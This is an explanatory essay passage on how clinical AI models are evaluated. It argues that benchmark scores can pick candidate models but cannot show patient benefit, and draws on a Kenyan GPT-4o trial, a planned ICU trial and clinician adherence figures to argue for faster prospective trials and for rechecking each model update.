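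*Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* had not started recruiting by May 2026. According to Syfrah's copy of the registration, it will randomise individual intensive care patients, initially at two community hospitals. MedPath, a trial directory, lists a planned size of about 1,000 patients, with medical errors as the main outcome and death within 90 days as a secondary one. If a quarter of the control patients die, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in deaths only if the rate fell to about 18%. It could easily miss a smaller reduction that would still be valuable.

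### Choosing candidates and justifying use

In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue that developers and hospitals should use benchmarks only to find candidate models, never to justify using a model on patients. They point out that some models with top benchmark scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, and policies that reward developers for clinical evidence.

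An earlier abstract of *Position* argued that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness, while the later one argues that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The later claim is easier to defend, because a score can help show which model is better without showing whether clinicians will follow the model's advice or patients will benefit. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly treats exam-style benchmarks as an early signal that is insufficient for judging clinical readiness.

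Some evidence also supports using benchmarks to pick candidates. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that the ranking of algorithms largely carried over from randomly generated prediction tasks to clinically meaningful ones, and from one dataset to another. But the study used only two datasets and measured predictions, so it doesn't show that exam scores rank language models by the quality of their treatment advice.

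The usual objection to trials is that they take too long when models change within months. DiMe, a digital medicine society, reports that many systems in the published literature no longer represent those in use. The Kenyan trial, which tested GPT-4o, is an example. Its sponsor, the health organisation PATH (2025), announced it in March 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, Wu and colleagues had tested physicians with GPT-5.4.

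However, enrolling the patients took only 12 weeks. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and accepted it almost six months after that. Researchers could save much of this time by preparing the analysis in advance and publishing early results. The language model itself was also cheap, at about four US cents per patient. Slow publication is a good reason to speed up trials, but a benchmark score still isn't evidence that patients benefit.

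### What carries over to the next model

Evidence about people and clinics probably applies best to later trials. Researchers planning a trial can use the Kenyan failure rate and design effect to calculate its sample size, and can expect clinicians to ignore many alerts unless the software changes. Raman and colleagues propose a shared database of trials that records which assumptions researchers have tested, such as whether patients follow a model's advice, and where they tested them. They argue that checking how people phrase their questions takes only a few samples from the intended setting, so hospitals can reserve expensive trials for studying behaviour and outcomes.

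Even this evidence can go out of date. A newer model might produce shorter advice or a question about a missing fact, and clinicians might then follow its advice more often. Hospitals should recheck how people use the advice after a major update.

The Kenyan figures also suggest that getting clinicians to follow more of the advice would help more than improving the advice itself. If clinicians followed good and bad advice equally often, they fully followed appropriate advice in about 18% of red alerts. Making all the advice appropriate would raise this only to 19.5%, while doubling the share of advice that clinicians follow would raise it to about 36%.

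When a model is updated, evidence about its errors is the least likely to still apply. A new version can be better on average but dangerous for a group of patients whom the old one handled well. A hospital should test every new version on its retrospective cases and in a short silent run, and examine severe errors separately. If the new version passes, the hospital can randomise clinicians to use either it or the old one, have a panel compare their decisions, and keep counting deaths and admissions. A continuing trial of this kind can add new versions and drop old ones without recruiting clinics and setting up follow-up again each time.
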